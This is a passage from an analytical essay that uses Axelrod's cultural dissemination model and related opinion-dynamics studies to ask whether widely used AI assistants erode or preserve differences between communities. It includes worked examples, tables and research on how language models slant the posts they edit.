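Peres and Fontanari could not explain in 2009 why the source had this effect, but they did in *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained* (2011). They start from the extreme case in which p = 1 and people listen only to the source. Everyone who shares at least one trait with the message eventually adopts all of it, and everyone else never changes. If traits are random, the fraction of the population that never changes is (1 − 1/q)^F, which is also the chance that two neighbours start with no traits in common.

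| Features (F) | Traits per feature (q) | Immune fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 35 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.005 |

The third row has the settings of the 2005 simulations, in which three people out of four started out immune.

When p is below 1, people also listen to their neighbours, and an immune person can pick up one of the message's traits from a neighbour and stop being immune. The weaker the source, the more often this happens. Peres and Fontanari conclude that the effect is not puzzling, because contact between neighbours is what makes people alike, and a strong source reduces that contact.

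This explanation is convincing and compatible with the one from 2005. The immune fraction measures how many people have to depend on their neighbours, and the speed of conversion helps to explain why a strong source leaves so many of them stranded. The explanation also affects how the result applies to an assistant, because the simulated source preserves differences by replacing, as p rises, conversations that would have removed them. If people consulted an assistant and still talked to each other as much as before, this part of the argument would not apply.

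The last row of the table is a serious problem for the argument, because with fifty features and ten traits per feature, only one person in 200 is immune. Even if people stopped talking to each other, the other 199 would end up identical to the message. For half the population to be immune with fifty features, each feature would need about 73 equally popular traits. Whether the model predicts lasting difference or erosion therefore depends on how many features are used to describe people, with a longer list favoring erosion.

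However, people may need to agree with a source on more than one feature before they take it seriously. With fifty features and ten traits, a random person agrees with the message on five features on average. If people ignored any source that agreed with them on fewer than five, the message could not influence about 43 percent of them at the start. The argument can therefore hold even with many features if Axelrod's rule is made only slightly stricter, although some of those people would later become open to the message by copying their neighbours.

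The formula also assumes that all traits are equally popular, which makes immunity look too common if the source repeats majority opinions. Suppose there are five features with five options each, and 40 percent of people choose the most popular option for each feature. If their choices were independent, only about 8 percent would disagree with the majority on everything, compared with 33 percent in the first row. But opinions tend to be correlated, and someone who rejects the majority view on religion may well reject it on other matters too. This raises the figure above 8 percent, especially in communities whose members all disagree with the majority about the same things.

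### Many regions or one large one

Whether the source preserved diversity in these runs depends on how one measures it. Axelrod counted regions. Physicists more often measure the share of the population that belongs to the largest region. The next table gives both results for very large populations with five features and five traits, calculated from the formulas that Peres and Fontanari fitted to their simulations. (Their formula for the share of people outside the largest region is 1820 × p^4.6.)

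| Broadcast strength (p) | Regions per million people | People outside the largest region, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 9 | 28 |
| 0.03 | 56 | 180 |
| 0.05 | 520 | 1,900 |

At p = 0.05, a population of a million contains about 520 regions, compared with a single region if there were no source. One of these regions matches the message and contains 99.8 percent of the people, while the others contain about three people each. Diversity has therefore increased greatly by Axelrod's measure, although the population is almost completely uniform by the physicists' measure.

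Neither measure shows whether communities differ from each other. If the grid were a country with districts of 10,000 people, at p = 0.05 each district would contain about 19 people outside the largest region, scattered in tiny groups, so the districts would be nearly indistinguishable. They would also be nearly indistinguishable if people listened only to the source. About a third of each district would then keep its original opinions, but with the same random mixture of views in every district, so the remaining disagreement would be almost entirely between individuals rather than between communities.

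The largest region does not always match the message. Gandica, Charmell and colleagues (2011), in *Cluster size entropy in the Axelrod model of social influence*, ran the model on 40 by 40 grids with p between 0.2 and 0.8 and found that, for an intermediate range of q, the largest region shared no traits with the message. Pinto, Balenzuela and Dorso (2015), in *Setting the Agenda*, found the same on 50 by 50 grids with ten features, where this region covered 10 to 25 percent of the population. In all their runs, more than 10 percent of people still matched the message, but they could be scattered over many separate regions.

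Peres and Fontanari found that the region matching the message was always the largest, and larger than all the others combined, but these results show that this does not hold for every number of traits. A region with a quarter of the population is also big enough to look like a community. However, both of the later papers used small grids, so it is not clear that such regions would cover a noticeable share of a whole country.

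### When people out of reach can find each other

On a grid, immune people can meet only four neighbours, most of whom may already match the message, so their prospects improve if they can meet people further away. González-Avella, Cosenza and colleagues (2008), in *Spontaneous ordering against an external field in nonequilibrium systems*, simulated 2,500 people who could all meet each other, with ten features. Without a source, this population became uniform unless there were around 10,000 or more traits per feature. A weak source determined which culture everyone shared. But with a strong source and more than about fifteen traits per feature, the largest group shared no traits with the message.

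In a random population with ten features, half the people are immune to the source when each feature has fifteen possible traits. The source quickly converts the people it can reach, which cuts them off from the rest. The rest can still influence each other, and because they can all meet, they gradually become a large group that agrees on everything and shares nothing with the source.

This result depends on long-distance contact. The paper also placed people on a grid, with three features and p = 0.5, and replaced some links between neighbours with links to random people. With no random links, whenever the grid would have become uniform without a source, everyone on it matched the message. As the number of random links rose, a large group with a culture different from the message appeared and grew, though it never covered the whole population. In Axelrod's model without a source, long-distance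 links make uniformity more likely, so a strong source reverses their effect.

Something similar can happen with opinions that differ by degree. In another version of the model, each person had one opinion between 0 and 1 and ignored anyone whose opinion was too far from their own. The source's message was 1, an extreme of the scale. When people listened only to opinions within a distance of less than about half the scale, a strong source persuaded people near 1, but the largest group formed around a different opinion. More people would be close enough to listen to an assistant with moderate opinions.

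In *Against mass media trends*, Cosenza, Gavidia and González-Avella (2019) simulated 800 people who could all meet and were exposed to a source that repeated the most common traits, as in the 2001 simulations. A very weak source left the population uniform. With a stronger source and certain numbers of traits, almost everyone ended up in one of two groups. The larger group matched the source's message, while the smaller had nothing in common with it and could grow to nearly half the population. This effect was stronger in larger populations.

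This split is the model's best support for lasting difference, because the group that resists the source is large and would last. In the version Cosenza and colleagues tested, the split required each person to be linked to at least 23 percent of the population, about 184 people out of 800. They call this a small fraction, but in a country of ten million it would be 2.3 million people. Nobody knows that many people, although it may be possible to come across that many online.

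Even then, the two groups form among people who started with random opinions and could meet anyone, so they are not communities in the ordinary sense. Members of both would live in every town. The simulations suggest that a widely used assistant could divide a society into those who agree with it and those who don't. This new division could run through existing communities while the differences between those communities disappeared.

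### Communities that already exist

All of these simulations start with individuals who have random traits, and most use settings at which the population would have become uniform without a source. Where a source increases diversity, it does so by stopping some of these individuals from converging. The simulations have no established communities at the start whose distinct opinions could be eroded.

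The model's outcome depends heavily on its starting state. San Miguel and colleagues began with a patch of one culture surrounded by another that shared a single feature with it, and the patch dissolved. *Signs of universality in the structure of culture* (2015) reports significantly different outcomes for runs starting from real survey answers and runs starting from random ones. In *Reconciling long-term cultural diversity and short-term collective social behavior* (2011), real opinions ended up in fewer cultures than either random opinions or real answers shuffled among the respondents, when people were equally willing to listen to those who differed from them. None of these runs included a source, but they are a reason not to apply results for random individuals directly to real populations.

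The immune fraction also applies to whole communities. Suppose a country has ten communities with no contact between them. Each is uniform and has a random culture, and the message is also random. With five features and ten possible traits for each, a community has a 59 percent chance of sharing no traits with the message, so about six of the ten would keep their cultures. The other four would adopt the whole message, as both communities did in the earlier example with the message 11111, leaving the country with about seven cultures.

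A source cannot break up a community that is already uniform, because it eventually converts either every member or nobody. The fragmentation in the simulations can happen only where people start out different from their neighbors.

A source can still widen the gap between two communities that share a border. Suppose everyone in A has the culture 12222, everyone in B has 32444, and the message is again 11111. A and B agree on the second feature, so without a source they would gradually merge. But only A shares a trait with the message. If the source is strong, A will probably become 11111 before many people in B have copied a 1 from across the border. A and B then have nothing in common, so they stay different for good.

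In this example, the model does produce growing difference, and the result does not depend on random individuals. Between-community diversity ends up higher than it would have been without the source, but only because A has replaced its own opinions with the source's. The example could therefore reassure someone concerned about B's opinions, but not A's. It also requires two communities that were already merging, so it fits poorly with communities that have stayed distinct for centuries.

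Immunity also depends on the message not adapting to the people who reject it. Pinto and colleagues tested a source that kept one opinion fixed and changed its other nine traits to the most common ones among people who did not yet share that opinion. Everyone ended up identical to the source at every strength and number of traits they tried. An assistant that kept its view on one issue but found common ground with users who disagreed with it would be closer to this source than to one with a fixed message.

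### Societies that stay divided without a source

Societies with more than the critical number of traits are a fairer comparison, because they remain divided if left alone. In *Local versus global interactions in nonequilibrium transitions* (2006), González-Avella, Eguíluz and colleagues concluded that even an extremely weak source would make a very large society of this kind uniform. They reasoned that the source acts like noise, because an occasional trait picked up from it can reopen some closed borders. Their evidence came from grids no larger than 70 by 70, on which the number of regions per person fell as the grid grew.

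Peres and Fontanari tested this claim in their 2012 paper on grids of up to 1,000 by 1,000, mostly with two features and eight traits, and rejected it. The number of regions per person fell at first as grids became larger, but then levelled off far above zero. For very large grids they estimated the following:

| Source | Regions per 100 people |
|---|---|
| None | 42.5 |
| Extremely weak | 36 |
| Very strong, with a little contact between neighbours | 53 |
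| Very strong, with no contact between neighbours | 87 |

An extremely weak source therefore removes about 15 percent of the regions, and the society stays divided. Peres and Fontanari say that a source reduces diversity whatever its strength, but their figures support this only for weak sources. A very strong source leaves more regions than no source at all. They found the same pattern when they placed people in a line, with five features and ten traits.

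The figures fit the idea of immunity well. With two features and eight traits, 77 percent of people start with nothing in common with the message, so they can change only through their neighbours. A weak source lets people interact again across some cultural borders and leaves neighbours much more time to influence each other than a strong source does.

These regions are also too small to be much like communities, averaging 2.4 people without a source and 2.8 with an extremely weak one. The result shows that a source need not make a divided population uniform, which counts against the strongest version of the case for erosion. It is weaker evidence about large groups of people who already agree, because these runs contained hardly any such groups.

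Both groups of researchers agree on one exception, a source that gives each person the most common traits among their own neighbours. In 2006 and 2007, González-Avella and colleagues found that this local source removed more differences than one that sends everyone the same message. Peres and Fontanari found that it made people arranged in a line completely uniform, and that on a grid the number of regions grew much more slowly than the population.

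An assistant that adapted its answers to the opinions around each user would be a little like this local source. It would remove differences among random individuals faster than an assistant with one message for everyone. In a community that was already uniform, it would only repeat what people thought, so nobody would change.

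## The case that an assistant breaks the model's pairwise assumption

The arguments for erosion and for lasting difference both treat the assistant as an extra neighbour. If that description is a bad one, Axelrod's model may predict nothing about the assistant. It matters which parts of the description are wrong, because changing some has little effect on the outcome while changing others reverses it.

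### How an assistant differs from a neighbour

A simulated broadcast source is a virtual neighbour that follows the pairwise rule, because it influences one person at a time. But an assistant differs from a real neighbour in more ways than a broadcast source does.

| A neighbour in Axelrod's model | An assistant | Does a fixed broadcast source share the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Has a place on the grid and at most four contacts | Has no location and can reach every user | Yes |
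| Also copies from the people who copy from it | Keeps its opinions whatever a user thinks | Yes |
| Meets one person at a time | Holds millions of conversations at once | Only through the broadcast strength |
| Passes on a feature that the computer picks at random | Answers the question that the user asks | No |
| Passes on its own trait exactly | May reword what one person writes to another | No |
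| Never changes the way it works | May change when its developer retrains it on what users write | No |

*The role of zealots in the spread of linguistic traits* (2025), which applies Axelrod's model to languages, describes zealots, who resist change, and "superagents", with whom everyone can interact however few traits they share. An assistant with only the first two differences, having no location and never changing its mind, would therefore fit into existing versions of the model.

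The influence of an assistant that talks to everyone depends on whether the computer picks the speaker or the listener first. Axelrod's model picks the listener first, whereas Horn, Banisch and colleagues (2026), in *Success-Driven User Activity Contributes to Online Polarization*, pick the speaker first. They point out that the order makes no difference if everyone has the same number of contacts, but an assistant has far more than anyone else. Suppose a million people each have four neighbours and the assistant as a fifth contact. If the computer picks the listener first, one in five of the interactions that reach a given person comes from the assistant. If it picks the speaker first, the assistant speaks no more often than anyone else, and only about one in 800,000 of those interactions comes from it. The simulations with a broadcast source avoid the problem by setting the broadcast strength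 directly, but then the model provides no basis for choosing that strength.

Which questions users ask can also change the outcome. In the earlier example, community A had the culture 12222, community B had 33133, and the message 11111 eventually converted both. If nobody in either community ever asks about the fifth feature, A ends at 11112 and B at 11113. They keep that difference as long as they have no contact with each other. If they do have contact, they will soon influence each other on the fifth feature, even though the assistant never discussed it, because they now agree on the other four. Before they used the assistant, they agreed on none, so neither could influence the other.

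When an assistant rewords messages, it breaks a more basic rule of the model, that traits are copied exactly. *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model* calls this "perfect copying". The reader of an edited message may pick up an opinion that the writer doesn't hold.

### One person who addresses many

Before anyone asked about assistants, researchers had changed the pairwise rule to model social media, where people usually post to all their contacts at once. In *Communication in Online Social Networks Fosters Cultural Isolation*, Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2018) let one person send the same trait to every neighbour. Each neighbour then adopts it with a probability equal to their own overlap with the sender. The rest of Axelrod's model is unchanged.

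Their illustration has four people who all know each other and have three features each. With one digit per feature, the sender is 111, two friends are both 211, and the fourth person is 222. The fourth person matches the sender on no feature but matches both friends on the first.

If the sender passes the 1 on the first feature to only one friend, the group becomes 111, 111, 211 and 222. The friend who didn't hear the message still shares the 2 on the first feature with the fourth person, so those two can still influence each other. If both friends hear the message and adopt the trait, the group becomes 111, 111, 111 and 222. Because the message reached both friends instead of one, the fourth person now shares nothing with anyone and can never change again.

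This could have been an effect of timing, since one post can influence as many people as several conversations. To check, Keijzer and colleagues calculated where every possible starting arrangement would end up for four people with three features, each of which could take two values.

| Final state | One listener at a time | All contacts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees | 80.1% | 71.3% |
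| One person isolated | 13.5% | 21.5% |
| Two opposed pairs | 6.4% | 7.3% |

The effect is larger in bigger groups. *Opinion Dynamics in Online Social Media* (Keijzer, 2022), a thesis that includes the same study, reports 1,000 runs of each version with 100 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours. When people spoke to one neighbour at a time, at least one person ended up isolated in 1.2 percent of runs, and groups of 2 to 99 people survived in 1.6 percent. When they addressed everyone, those figures rose to 7.7 percent and 49.4 percent. Larger populations also became less likely to end with a single culture, which reverses one of Axelrod's most surprising results.

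Keijzer attributes this to how a local group influences a member who picks up an outside trait. In the pairwise version, another member who speaks has only a one in eight chance of addressing that person. When people address all their neighbours, every message from a member reaches that person, who soon rejoins the group. Outside traits therefore have less time to spread and reopen a closed border.

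Both effects depend on a person's contacts knowing each other. When Keijzer rewired the network at random, so that a person's contacts no longer had many contacts in common, the extra clusters mostly disappeared. The extra clusters also became rare when people had many features or many possible traits per feature. However, in a network of 49 people who were all in contact, only about 65 percent of runs ended in agreement.

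An assistant only partly resembles someone who posts to everyone. If it replaced the sender in the example and gave both friends the same answer on the same day, it would isolate the fourth person just as effectively. But friends usually ask it different questions at different times. If one friend asks a month after the other, the fourth person has a month to influence that friend. The assistant is therefore most likely to isolate people when many others ask about the same thing at once, for instance during an election.

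### People who weigh several contacts together

The opposite change lets several neighbours influence one listener at once. Flache and Macy (2011), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, argue that the pairwise rule treats culture like a disease, which a person can catch from one carrier however many healthy neighbours they have. People more often look at what several others do before they change.

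In this version, the computer picks a person and decides separately whether to include each neighbour, with a probability equal to that neighbour's overlap with the person. It then picks a feature, and the person adopts the most common trait for that feature among the included neighbours, but keeps their own if it ties for first place.

Flache and Macy tested how well diversity survives noise under each rule, with five features, fifteen traits and up to 84 neighbours per person. Noise included random trait changes and mistakes about who is similar. With pairwise influence and 10,000 people, distinct groups could survive only if the noise rate was between one in a million and one in 10,000.

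With voting, the same population kept many cultures at every noise rate from one in a million to one in ten, and the largest region never held more than about 6 percent of the people. Diversity also increased with population size. With only 100 people, one culture usually held more than 80 percent of the population once noise reached one in a thousand.

This is much better protection than Axelrod's closed borders offer, but it may be temporary. When Flache and Macy extended some runs tenfold, the largest region grew from 82 to 94 percent of the population in runs with 100 people, from 19 to 20 percent with 1,024, and from 2.7 to 3.0 percent with 10,000. They could not rule out that every population would eventually become uniform. Regions were also small, averaging about eight people in the most diverse runs with 10,000 people.

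Flache and Macy say that one metric feature, meaning one whose values lie on a scale, is enough to produce a single culture even when people weigh several contacts together. This kind of voting therefore strengthens the case for lasting differences in things like religion or language, but does little to strengthen it for views on how high taxes should be.

If an assistant is one voice among several, voting can prevent it from changing a community that already agrees. Suppose a member of A and all four of their neighbours have the culture 12222. Under the pairwise rule, the message 11111 eventually converts A. Under the voting rule, the assistant gets one vote for a 1 and the neighbours cast four for a 2, so without noise neither this member nor anyone else in A ever changes.

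That result depends on people weighing their neighbours' views together with the assistant's answer. Someone who consults it alone and decides at once has only one contact to weigh, which is the same as pairwise copying. Someone who asks an assistant whether to vaccinate a child and then talks to relatives is closer to the voting rule. Rodríguez and Moreno found that a source which reaches everyone pushed a population towards uniformity even when people responded to several others at once. This doesn't settle the question for communities, because a mixed population may have no local majority to outvote the source.

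### What assistants do to other people's messages

An assistant can also influence people who never consult it, because they may read posts it has edited for others. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured how such editing changes the opinion in a text, then modelled how those changes would affect a whole network.

One study gave nine language models from five families sentences and short posts that people had written about 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and atheism. The models were told to draft a post from a sentence or improve an existing post while keeping the author's voice and meaning. Five classifiers for each topic then scored the original and the new text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing each with typical human texts on either side.

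A model that only made everyone sound more certain would push supporters towards 1 and opponents towards 0. Tsirtsis and colleagues averaged the changes over similar numbers of posts from each side to find a slant in one direction. They left edits that switched a post's side out of the main analysis, since a user would be unlikely to post one.

Google's gemma-3-12b-it made posts more favourable to their topic on every topic except atheism, where it made them less favourable. Models from other families mostly shifted posts in the same directions, although some showed no clear slant on some topics. The slant was only moderately correlated (0.41) with the opinion a model gave when asked. On atheism, the models gave favourable opinions but made other people's posts less favourable. Asking an assistant for its opinion is therefore an unreliable way to predict how it will edit.

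The direction of a slant can also depend on a single line of instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on X in which the Grok model explains a post, and tested it on 39 posts for abortion rights and 39 against. Grok's statements supported the post 35 percent of the time when it was for abortion rights and most of the time when it was against. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they removed an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives.

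These measurements are good evidence that edits are not neutral, but weaker evidence of how much the edits affect readers, because classifiers rather than people scored most of the texts. Nobody tested whether authors would have accepted the changes.

### The assistant as an invisible neighbour

To work out the long-run effect, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a different kind of model from Axelrod's. It extends one by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen from 1990, in which an opinion is a number between 0 and 1 and people compromise instead of copying. Each person also has an innate opinion, which is the one they started with and keep being drawn back to. At every step, person i forms a new opinion by the rule

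x_i(t+1) = λ_i · x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) · Σ_j W_ij · f(x_j(t))

Here x_i(0) is person i's innate opinion, and the stubbornness λ_i is the weight person i gives it. W_ij is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j, so each person's shares add up to 1. The function f describes the assistant's editing, so if person j holds the opinion x_j, others see f(x_j). Without an assistant, f(x_j) = x_j and the rule is Friedkin and Johnsen's.

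In the simplest version, f(x) = m · x + (1 − m) · ν, where m is the share of the original opinion that survives the edit and ν is the neutral point, the one opinion that the assistant leaves unchanged. If m is 0.9 and ν is 0.8, the assistant moves a post at 0.2 to 0.26.

With this substituted into the rule, each new opinion has three parts. A person with a stubbornness of 0.3, when m = 0.9, gives 30 percent of the weight to their innate opinion, 63 percent to what their contacts really think, and 7 percent to the neutral point. Tsirtsis and colleagues call the assistant an "invisible neighbor" because it influences everyone as a contact with a fixed opinion would, although nobody in the model asks for its view.

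The rewording is close to the fixed source in some versions of Axelrod's model, which suggests that it isn't a radical departure. The rest of the rule differs greatly from Axelrod's, because people here never stop paying attention to someone over a disagreement and never forget their initial opinions.

A small slant can grow as it passes through the network, because people repeat opinions the assistant has already shifted, and the assistant then shifts them again. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated this on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with editing rules they estimated from gemma-3-12b-it's edits. When 60 percent of users had the model edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion eventually moved up to 8.9 times as far as a single round of edits would have moved it.

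That number is a ratio, which can be large simply because the one-off bias is small, so it is a poor measure of the size of the shift. It was also the highest among many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinion. In the simplest version of the model, if everyone is equally stubborn and contacts influence each other equally, the ratio is (1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)), where λ is stubbornness. It is always below (1 − λ)/λ, which is 2.3 for a stubbornness of 0.3 and 9 for a stubbornness of 0.1. A ratio near 9 is therefore possible only if people are weakly attached to their original views.

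### Two communities that move part of the way

Tsirtsis and colleagues study the average opinion of a whole network, but their equation can also describe differences between communities. The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose two communities have no contact with each other, and everyone's innate opinion is 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. As before, stubbornness is 0.3, m is 0.9 and the neutral point is 0.8.

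The first community already agrees with the assistant, so it stays at 0.80. The second moves from 0.20 to 0.242, then 0.268, then 0.285, in ever smaller steps. It stops where the next step would change nothing, which is the solution of

x = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.63 × x + 0.07 × 0.8

This gives x = 0.116/0.37, or about 0.31. The gap between the communities has fallen from 0.60 to about 0.49, and it will not fall further however long people keep using the assistant.

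In general, the share of the gap that remains is λ/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)). The table shows what happens to an initial gap of 0.60.

| Stubbornness (λ) | Gap left if edits keep 90% of the opinion | Gap left if edits keep 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neutral point does not appear in the formula. An assistant with a neutral point of 0.5, halfway between the communities, would move them to about 0.74 and 0.26, which again leaves a gap of 0.49. Removing an assistant's political slant would therefore change where the communities move but would not protect the difference between them.

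The same arithmetic may explain a result in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a simulation study in which neutral language models influenced groups of like-minded people more than mixed groups. If the neutral point is 0.5, a mixed group whose opinions average 0.5 keeps the same average because the pulls on its two sides cancel out, while a group in which everyone is at 0.2 moves as a whole. The study offers a similar explanation, that even a neutral model introduces a view that a like-minded group lacks, and presents the effect as a hypothesis for others to test. If the effect holds, the communities with the most distinctive opinions would change the most, the opposite of what the voting rule implies.

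The assistant can also erode the differences between communities without reducing disagreement within them. Suppose members of a community vary in their innate opinions, and each gives equal attention to everyone in it. The assistant then shifts all their opinions by the same amount, so they still disagree with each other as much as they would have without it, while the averages of the two communities move closer together.

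Ordinary contact between communities can narrow the gap more than the assistant does here. If everyone gave a tenth of their attention to the other community and nobody used an assistant, the gap would fall from 0.60 to 0.41. Adding the assistant would reduce it to 0.36.

### Why people stop halfway

In Axelrod's model, a community either adopts the whole message or keeps its own culture. Here it ends up somewhere in between, because stubbornness pulls people back toward their own opinions. Representing opinions as numbers isn't enough to produce this result. If stubbornness is zero, the second community ends at exactly 0.8, even if the edits are barely noticeable, because the edits never stop.

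The innate opinion provides that pull, which grows stronger as people move further from where they started, until the two forces are equal. People in Axelrod's model don't remember their original traits. Someone who replaces a 2 with a 1 can only get the 2 back from somebody else, so each change starts from the result of the last. If people in his model sometimes returned to their original traits, it too would often stop short of uniformity.

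In Axelrod's model, homophily makes a community that shares nothing with the message immune to it. In the equation that Tsirtsis and colleagues use, the weights stay the same however large the disagreement, so no community is immune, and the assistant pulls hardest on those furthest from its neutral point. This also removes the strange effect that a stronger source can leave more differences than a weaker one. In the example with two communities, heavier editing always leaves a smaller gap between them.

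Whether people have lasting innate opinions is therefore more important than whether they interact in pairs. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite experiments and field data in support of Friedkin and Johnsen's model. Upbringing, economic interests and religious institutions could pull people back towards a community's traditional view. But these influences can change too. For example, parents who use an assistant may pass on opinions that it has already changed.

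If each generation starts from the opinions at which the previous one ended, the gap of 0.60 falls to 0.49 in the first generation, 0.39 in the second and 0.32 in the third. After five generations it is 0.21, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Convergence can therefore be partial within a lifetime and nearly complete over a century or two, if the assistant's neutral point stays the same for that long. The later numbers deserve little weight if assistants are likely to change much faster than that.

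### An assistant that learns from its users

Treating the neutral point as fixed is a simplification, because developers may train new versions of an assistant on text that its users wrote. The assistant and its users then influence each other, as neighbours do in Axelrod's model. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) compares a shared assistant that never changes with one that learns from its users. The paper covers people's language, such as their word choice and sentence structure, rather than their beliefs.

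The model represents each author's style as a set of frequencies for linguistic features. Each author has a preferred style that never changes. At every step, an author's style moves part of the way towards a mixture of their preferred style and the assistant's style. The assistant's share of the mixture, from 0 to 1, is the author's conformity.

With an assistant that never changes, each author ends up at their own mixture of their preferred style and the assistant's. If everyone's conformity is 0.6, the difference between any two authors shrinks to 40 percent of the difference between their preferred styles. Diversity vanishes only if all the mixtures are the same, as when everyone conforms completely, or when everyone is equally conformist and preferred the same style to begin with.

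Retraining the assistant on its users' writing affects which style becomes the norm, but doesn't stop users from moving towards it. The assistant's style moves towards that of its users as theirs moves towards the assistant's. If all users have the same conformity, and it is less than 1, the assistant ends at the average of their preferred styles, weighted by how much each user contributes to the training text. The differences between users are then exactly as large as they would have been with a fixed assistant.

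The outcome is different if authors vary in conformity. In the main simulations, which had 100 such authors, retraining the assistant led to less diversity than keeping it fixed. Part of that gap came from Thejaswi and colleagues' measure of diversity, which depends on where styles lie as well as how far apart they are.

The paper also considers an assistant with a separate version for each author. The more each version learns from its own author, the more diversity remains. If conformity is 0.6 and half of what each version learns comes from its own author, two authors keep 57 percent of their original difference instead of 40. If all of it does, they keep the whole difference.

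Using an assistant is voluntary, so people might choose not to conform. Thejaswi and colleagues therefore treat conformity as a decision in which writers gain from writing in the standard way, lose something by abandoning their own style, and enjoy being different from others. But a writer's distinctive style also makes everyone else's stand out more, and nobody takes this benefit into account when deciding.

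Suppose that, in the model's units, the standard style is worth 2, being different is worth 1, and the penalty for giving up one's own style is 1. Each author then adopts the assistant's style halfway, although the group would be best off if nobody did. Diversity, which the paper measures by squaring the differences, falls to a quarter of its best level. The calculation assumes that each author departs from the standard in a direction unrelated to everyone else's. Members of a community by definition depart in similar directions, so the exact numbers do not apply to communities.

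These results about language also may not apply to opinion, since two people can write in the same polished English and still disagree. The mathematics would work equally well if the features were opinions, but a fixed preferred opinion would then have the same role as the innate opinion in the equation for edited posts. Both models stop short of uniformity because they assume that people have something permanent to return to, so their agreement on this result is not independent evidence for it.

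### Whether a simple model has to match the details

Defenders of Axelrod's model can accept every difference in the first table. A simple model isolates one mechanism so that people can understand it, which it couldn't do if it included everything. Flache and Macy quote Axelrod's remark that "a simple model can only be suggestive and never definitive".

Horn and colleagues chose Axelrod's model for more practical reasons. Researchers understand it well, and evidence supports its two ingredients, homophily and social influence. Changing one assumption while keeping the rest then shows what that assumption does. They see such "toy models" as a way to find out which details must be accurate in a realistic simulation of a social network.

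For example, everyone speaks equally often in Axelrod's model, but Horn and colleagues made people more likely to speak the more often they had influenced others. In a pair of runs they describe as typical, with 100 people who each had 24 contacts, the population ended with a single culture when everyone was equally active. When influencing others made people more active, it ended in two groups with nothing in common and three isolated people. Most runs stayed deeply divided even when everyone was in contact with everyone else.

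Both versions had the same possible end states, but how often each one occurred differed. The same is true when people address all their contacts at once. These changes leave Axelrod's mechanism in place, and the model remains a reasonable guide to which outcomes are possible, though not to how likely each one is.

The split that Horn and colleagues found also requires several very active people who each dominate a different part of the network. A single assistant that gives everyone the same answers would have no rival, so their result is a poor reason to expect the assistant to divide people.

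The defence works less well for changes that create new end states. A lasting pull towards innate opinions lets communities settle at any distance from each other, which Axelrod's model cannot represent. Voting lets a community keep all its opinions despite having something in common with the assistant, which his model rules out when the assistant can raise any subject. Using the original model to predict what an assistant will do means assuming that neither effect matters much, and the model's simplicity is not evidence for that assumption about people.

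Under most of the changes to the model, a contact that two communities share can still make them more alike, even if they never meet. This happens when people copy whole traits, when they compromise, and when the assistant only edits what they write to each other. It does not happen under the voting rule if members always weigh the assistant's view against their neighbours', or under Axelrod's own rule if a community has nothing in common with the assistant.

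Experiments could test some of these assumptions. Keijzer proposes bringing four people into a laboratory to discuss three yes-or-no questions, either in pairs or by sending each message to the whole group. The same design would work with an assistant as a fifth participant. In some groups, members could consult it privately, and in others they could consult it in front of everyone. Researchers could invite people back weeks later to see whether they had returned to their original answers.

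## Does the assistant say the same thing to every community?

In most simulations with a central source, the source sends everyone the same message. An assistant that told each user what that user already thought would not spread views between communities, and it might make people more confident in the views that set them apart. How much an assistant erodes differences therefore depends on how much it adapts its answers to each user.

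In this example, worked by hand from Axelrod's rules, everyone in community A has the culture 12222 and everyone in neighboring community B has 13333. The communities agree on the first feature, so they would eventually merge if nobody used an assistant.

| What the assistant presents | What happens to A and B |
|---|---|
| 11111 to everyone | Everyone ends at 11111 |
| 12222 to members of A, 13333 to members of B | They trade traits across the border but never merge for good |
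| Each user's own traits | They merge anyway, but more slowly |

An assistant that copies its user's traits can't change the user, because it offers nothing new to adopt. It only takes up time the user could have spent with a neighbour, so if half of all interactions are with the assistant, the communities take about twice as long to merge. Sending each community its own message protects them much better, because the messages stay the same whatever users do. When a member of A picks up a 3 from across the border, A's message can turn it back into a 2, whereas a copying assistant would leave it as a 3.

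### How similar the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models repeat themselves and each other. They collected questions that people had put to GPT-4, kept those with many possible good answers, and chose 100 for the main test, including a request for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. More than 70 models answered each question 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of random variation, and the paper gives detailed results for 25 of these models.

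The researchers compared the answers using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content get similar lists. Two identical texts have a similarity score of 1, and answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the average score was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from two different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies in different countries, used some of the same phrases to advertise an imaginary iPhone case.

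These scores make the models look more alike than they are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to the same question share a topic, a language and usually a format. Using the original answers from 43 of the models, they found that pairs expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the answers into ideas. In one of the original tests, 61 percent of all pairs scored above 0.8, so some repetition remains to be explained.

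Counting ideas shows the repetition more directly. When models were asked for a metaphor involving time, 90 percent of the original answers compared it to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 81 percent did with 15 more recent models, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Across all twelve, the most common idea for each topic accounted for about 48 percent of the answers they could classify.

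They also object that nobody has measured how varied human answers would be, and a river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. They made a small attempt to collect human answers, but it failed because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.
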